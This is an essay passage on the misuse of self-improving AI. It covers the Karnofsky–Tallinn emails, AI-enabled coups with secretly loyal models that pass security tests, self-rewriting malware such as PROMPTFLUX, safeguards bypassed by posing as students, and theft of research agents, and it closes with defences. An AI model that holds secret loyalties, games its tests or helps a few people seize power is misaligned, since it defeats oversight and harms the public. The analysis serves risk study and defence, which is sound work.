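Reviewers, vetoes and safety cases help only if the people in charge want to prevent harm. In an email to Tallinn on 13 May 2011, Karnofsky called a powerful tool "an enormously dangerous entity", even if it worked perfectly and only reported information, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about someone using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a senseless goal. Tallinn replied a few days later that they roughly agreed, and that the risk of misuse, through a bug or malice, was too high.

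Karnofsky then narrowed the claim. He thought the tool would be dangerous if its user were greedy or malicious, but safe if the user had good intentions, particularly if the user would let others impose checks and balances. This is a demanding condition, because someone who sincerely wants to cure diseases but won't let anyone check her work would fail it.

### Karnofsky's greedy owner

On 26 May Karnofsky described what he would do if he were greedy and owned a tool that could improve its own general intelligence. He would start by asking it for weapons, without improving it, because he thought it could probably already design whatever he needed to take control. In June he added that a week's head start would be plenty. If he did try to improve the tool, he would run a loop that changed the prediction function until it produced a plan that was fast enough and likely enough to work.

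The loop installs changes without asking the owner, but it changes only the prediction function, so every version of the tool still just works out a plan, which the owner carries out himself. Karnofsky said the last thing he would want was to let the system modify itself "beyond recognition" and act on its own, especially if he had read the Singularity Institute's warnings. He wouldn't have relied on research on making AI friendly either, because he doubted that anyone could be confident enough in a system that had changed so much.

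A human in the loop does not protect against this, because that human is the one misusing the tool. He may understand every change, have plenty of time and good evidence, and be free to refuse or undo anything, but he approves the change because he wants what it will do. If he approves changes that harm other people at a higher rate than harmless ones, the ratio $a_h/a_g$ in the earlier formula for review is above 1, and his review makes harm more likely than random approval would.

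### What self-improvement adds

People can misuse a capable model even if it never improves itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers who got around the safeguards on Google's Gemini by posing as students or as contestants in security competitions. Self-improvement could make misuse more serious, partly by increasing a misuser's lead over everyone else.

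If two companies' systems double in capability every six months and one company is six months ahead, the leader's system is always twice as capable as its rival's. If the leader's system then speeds up its own development so that it doubles every three months, while the rival's still doubles every six, it will be eight times as capable as the rival's after a year.

The example assumes a strong feedback loop, which people dispute. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see researchers' use of AI as the early stages of the loop that I. J. Good imagined, while others see something more mundane.

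Rivals can also catch up by copying. In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to someone else's model and trains a new model on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. But rivals can distil only a model they can query. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* points out that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them. Someone planning to misuse such a system would have a reason to delay its release.

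A misuser may also need fewer accomplices. Suppose that a plan requires $n$ people, and that each would refuse or report it with probability $q$. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each person's chance of objecting, $q$, is 5%, a plan that needs 100 people has about a 0.6% chance of meeting no objection, compared with about 77% for a plan that needs five. Real accomplices don't decide independently, since leaders pick loyal people and one person's objection encourages others. Still, replacing people with AI reduces the number who might object.

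The AI might refuse harmful requests, because developers train base models to do so and can add checks to the harness. Anyone who controls the whole improvement cycle can remove both safeguards. Refusals are also fragile, as Shao and colleagues found when ordinary programming practice made agents more willing to write harmful software. Customers of a hosted model can change their harness but can't edit the weights or the company's checks. The people best placed to remove safeguards are therefore insiders, thieves and users of models with public weights.

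### Seizing power from inside

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what insiders could do in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies:

- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
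- The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are *secretly* loyal to them, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking.

Self-improvement matters most for two kinds of misuse, secret loyalties and exclusive access. A system that builds its own successors could pass a secret loyalty on to all of them, so conspirators might have to insert it only once. If the system's lead over others keeps growing, a few months of exclusive access could be enough for the conspirators to succeed.

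No such coup is known to have happened, so the argument depends on where AI research is heading. Anthropic reports that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, but Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Lab leaders still depend on many researchers who might notice something wrong.

Secret loyalties also require a model that can scheme on someone's behalf. According to IAPS's *AI Integrity*, published in June 2026, current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, though they may develop these abilities soon. A month later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Those agents weren't serving a conspirator, but the attack suggests that a lack of agency, at least, is less of an obstacle than IAPS thought.

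A more lasting reason for doubt is that whoever seizes power needs people or machines that can hold buildings, run factories and enforce orders, and rivals with nearly as good AI would resist. Tallinn said in June 2011 that a team relying on AI with only some human abilities would be open to attack wherever its AI was incompetent. He gave such a team a significant chance, though well below 50%, of preventing anyone from building general AI, perhaps by setting up a world government. The danger seems greatest where the plotters already command armed forces, and much smaller for a company acting alone.

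### Malware that rewrites itself

Criminals have tried something closer to literal self-modification. In June 2025 Google found PROMPTFLUX, a program that uses a decoy to hide that it is installing other software on a victim's computer. Its developer designed it to query Gemini periodically for new code that antivirus software wouldn't recognise. One version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite all of the program's code and include the rewriting instructions in each new copy.

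PROMPTFLUX didn't work. Its author had disabled the function that would have updated the program, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it couldn't compromise a device. Google then disabled the assets connected with it. Assured Intelligence (2025) quotes a criticism of the idea behind it: "Gemini doesn't know how to evade AV" (antivirus software). This may change, because PROMPTFLUX used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and newer models are much better at hacking.

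PROMPTFLUX also lacks part of the improvement cycle. As Google describes it, the program requests new code and saves the answer, apparently without an evaluator to check whether the new version works or is harder to detect. It therefore modifies itself but would improve only by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost nothing when its researchers always built on the latest working version, and PROMPTFLUX apparently lacks even a check that its latest version works.

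Google listed three of the five AI-developed malware families it analyzed as already in use in real operations, so the headline of Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) went further than Google's findings. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used one of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to write commands for collecting documents. HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, used Gemini to write the code for its next stage. Neither program rewrote itself. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no breakthrough from malware of this kind.

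The largest count comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which examined 405 samples of malware linked to AI in 2026. Most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. Only 12 had turned up on computers that the company protected, and its products blocked them all. Seven of the 12 were variants of FunkSec, a program that encrypts victims' files for ransom. Several researchers believe a language model partly wrote it. These figures probably make the defences look better than they are, because they come from a company that sells protection and omit malware that nobody detected or that attacked unprotected computers.

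SecurityWeek reports that the products needed no new method to detect these samples, and that existing methods include running a suspicious program in isolation and watching what it does. Rewriting the code doesn't help much against this, because a program that encrypts files for ransom still has to encrypt them, however often its code changes. So AI seems to help criminals mainly by letting them build and vary their programs faster, and self-rewriting seems to have added little so far.

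### Stealing or corrupting research agents

Outsiders could also steal or tamper with a laboratory's research agents. Sarma and colleagues already consider this a security problem, because these agents have an insider's access to the laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence how the laboratory develops future systems.

Someone who steals a self-improving system gets a copy of one version. If the laboratory's systems double in capability every six months, the copy is half as capable as the newest version after six months and a quarter as capable after a year. To keep up, the thief would have to continue the research, which takes many chips. Someone who tampers with an agent doesn't need chips, because the laboratory continues the research. The effect of the tampering can also outlast the agent, much as the insecure shortcut from Roesner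 and Kohno's poisoned benchmarks survived further rounds of improvement.

Thieves may not need to steal a model if they can learn the research ideas that make AI better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how to protect these ideas. A person can remember an idea and repeat it to someone else, whereas a model's weights take up a lot of storage. Strong protection therefore affects how researchers work, including remote work, travel and communication. Some measures might take years to prepare and require government support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide which ideas justify this level of protection.

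There is little public evidence of such attacks on leading laboratories. In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed and propaganda groups it tracks, but it did see frequent distillation attempts by companies and researchers. This is only mildly reassuring, because Google can track only the groups it knows about, and a successful theft might go unnoticed. IAPS thinks the industry's current security is probably insufficient against attackers such as nation-states.

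Tampering also doesn't require the abilities that IAPS found lacking in current models. A secretly loyal system would have to understand its situation and wait for the right moment, but an agent can write the same insecure line of code every time without any loyalty or plan, and an attacker who knows about the line can exploit it later.

### Open release and small groups

Anyone can already download code for agents that rewrite themselves, such as Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine. It raised a small open model's Polyglot score above GPT-5's by changing only the harness, although GPT-5 has, by one outside estimate, about 117 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers then used the same harness with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. A group that can't afford to run the improvement cycle could therefore benefit from a harness that someone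 else has improved.

Running the cycle isn't very expensive either. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run cost about $22,000, while Anthropic spent about 450,000 times as much on computing in one quarter of 2026. A small group can therefore afford the computing to improve a harness, but not to train a leading base model. Since the gains from a harness tend to level off while the model stays the same, small groups will probably remain behind the leading companies. The criminal market seems to fit this pattern. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers claim is an independent model, relies on commercial models with bypassed safeguards.

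Small groups can become more dangerous without catching up, because each better open model raises the limit on their gains. Nobody can recall copied weights. Google could cut PROMPTFLUX off from Gemini, but it couldn't have shut off a model on the attacker's own server. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed case of malware that runs its own model on a victim's computer, so the company that hosts the model can often still intervene.

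Open release also has safety benefits. Roesner and Kohno could study how poisoned benchmarks affect self-modifying agents because they could run several such agents themselves. Wide access also makes it harder for a few people to have exclusive use of a powerful system, one of the conditions for a coup. The argument for openness seems stronger for self-modifying code than for the weights of the most capable models. Keeping the code secret would achieve little because a competent programmer could rebuild much of it from a published description, whereas few organisations could afford to retrain the weights.

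### When the misuser loses control

On 15 May 2011, Tallinn accepted that someone could use an oracle to take over the world. But he thought it might be hard to do this "without inadvertently destroying the world in the process", because the "master" program might have a bug or the question might be ambiguous.

Karnofsky replied the same day, arguing that ambiguous wishes are a problem for an AI designed to bring about an outcome. His tool only reports, so its user can look at the plan, add a constraint and ask again. This answer works for a user who has time to read the plan and can understand it. But a plan for taking over a country would probably have thousands of steps and need constant changes as other people reacted. A user in a hurry would be tempted to let the system carry out the plan, which would make the system an agent.

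A plotter with few accomplices also has few people to notice mistakes. He has to trust the AI both to do the work and to check it. Concentrating so much power in systems that nobody else oversees makes it easier for them to escape his control too. If he has removed safeguards, he can't be sure that they protected only other people. Karnofsky's greedy owner understood enough of this to keep his system a tool. A more reckless owner might not, and losing control of the system could be worse for everyone than if his plot had succeeded.

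### Defences

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. These measures would make Karnofsky's checks and balances compulsory rather than dependent on a user's good intentions. In particular, no one should be able to direct the improvement cycle alone.

If two people must approve every major change, and each has a 2% chance of going along with misuse, the chance that both do is 0.04%, assuming they decide independently. They may not decide independently if they answer to the same person. The three vetoes in OpenAI's training guidelines would help prevent misuse by any one of the people who hold them, but would help much less against a chief executive with power over all three. An approver from outside the company would be more independent, but would need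 enough access to understand the changes.

Laboratories can also limit what a compromised agent or a dishonest employee can reach. IAPS recommends strict access controls, programmes to detect insider threats, and logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends checking training data for poisoned material and keeping records of that data for outsiders to audit. To protect against a coup, the company's own leaders must be unable to change these records, and someone outside must be able to read them. Records make misuse harder to hide from a regulator, a court or the rest of the staff, though they don't stop it by themselves.

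These defences can work against one another. Secrecy makes theft harder, but it also means fewer people know what a laboratory is building and could object. Sharing a system widely makes a coup harder, but it gives criminals more chances to obtain it. A reasonable compromise is to give access to the strongest systems and their records, under tight security, to a few institutions that don't answer to the same person.
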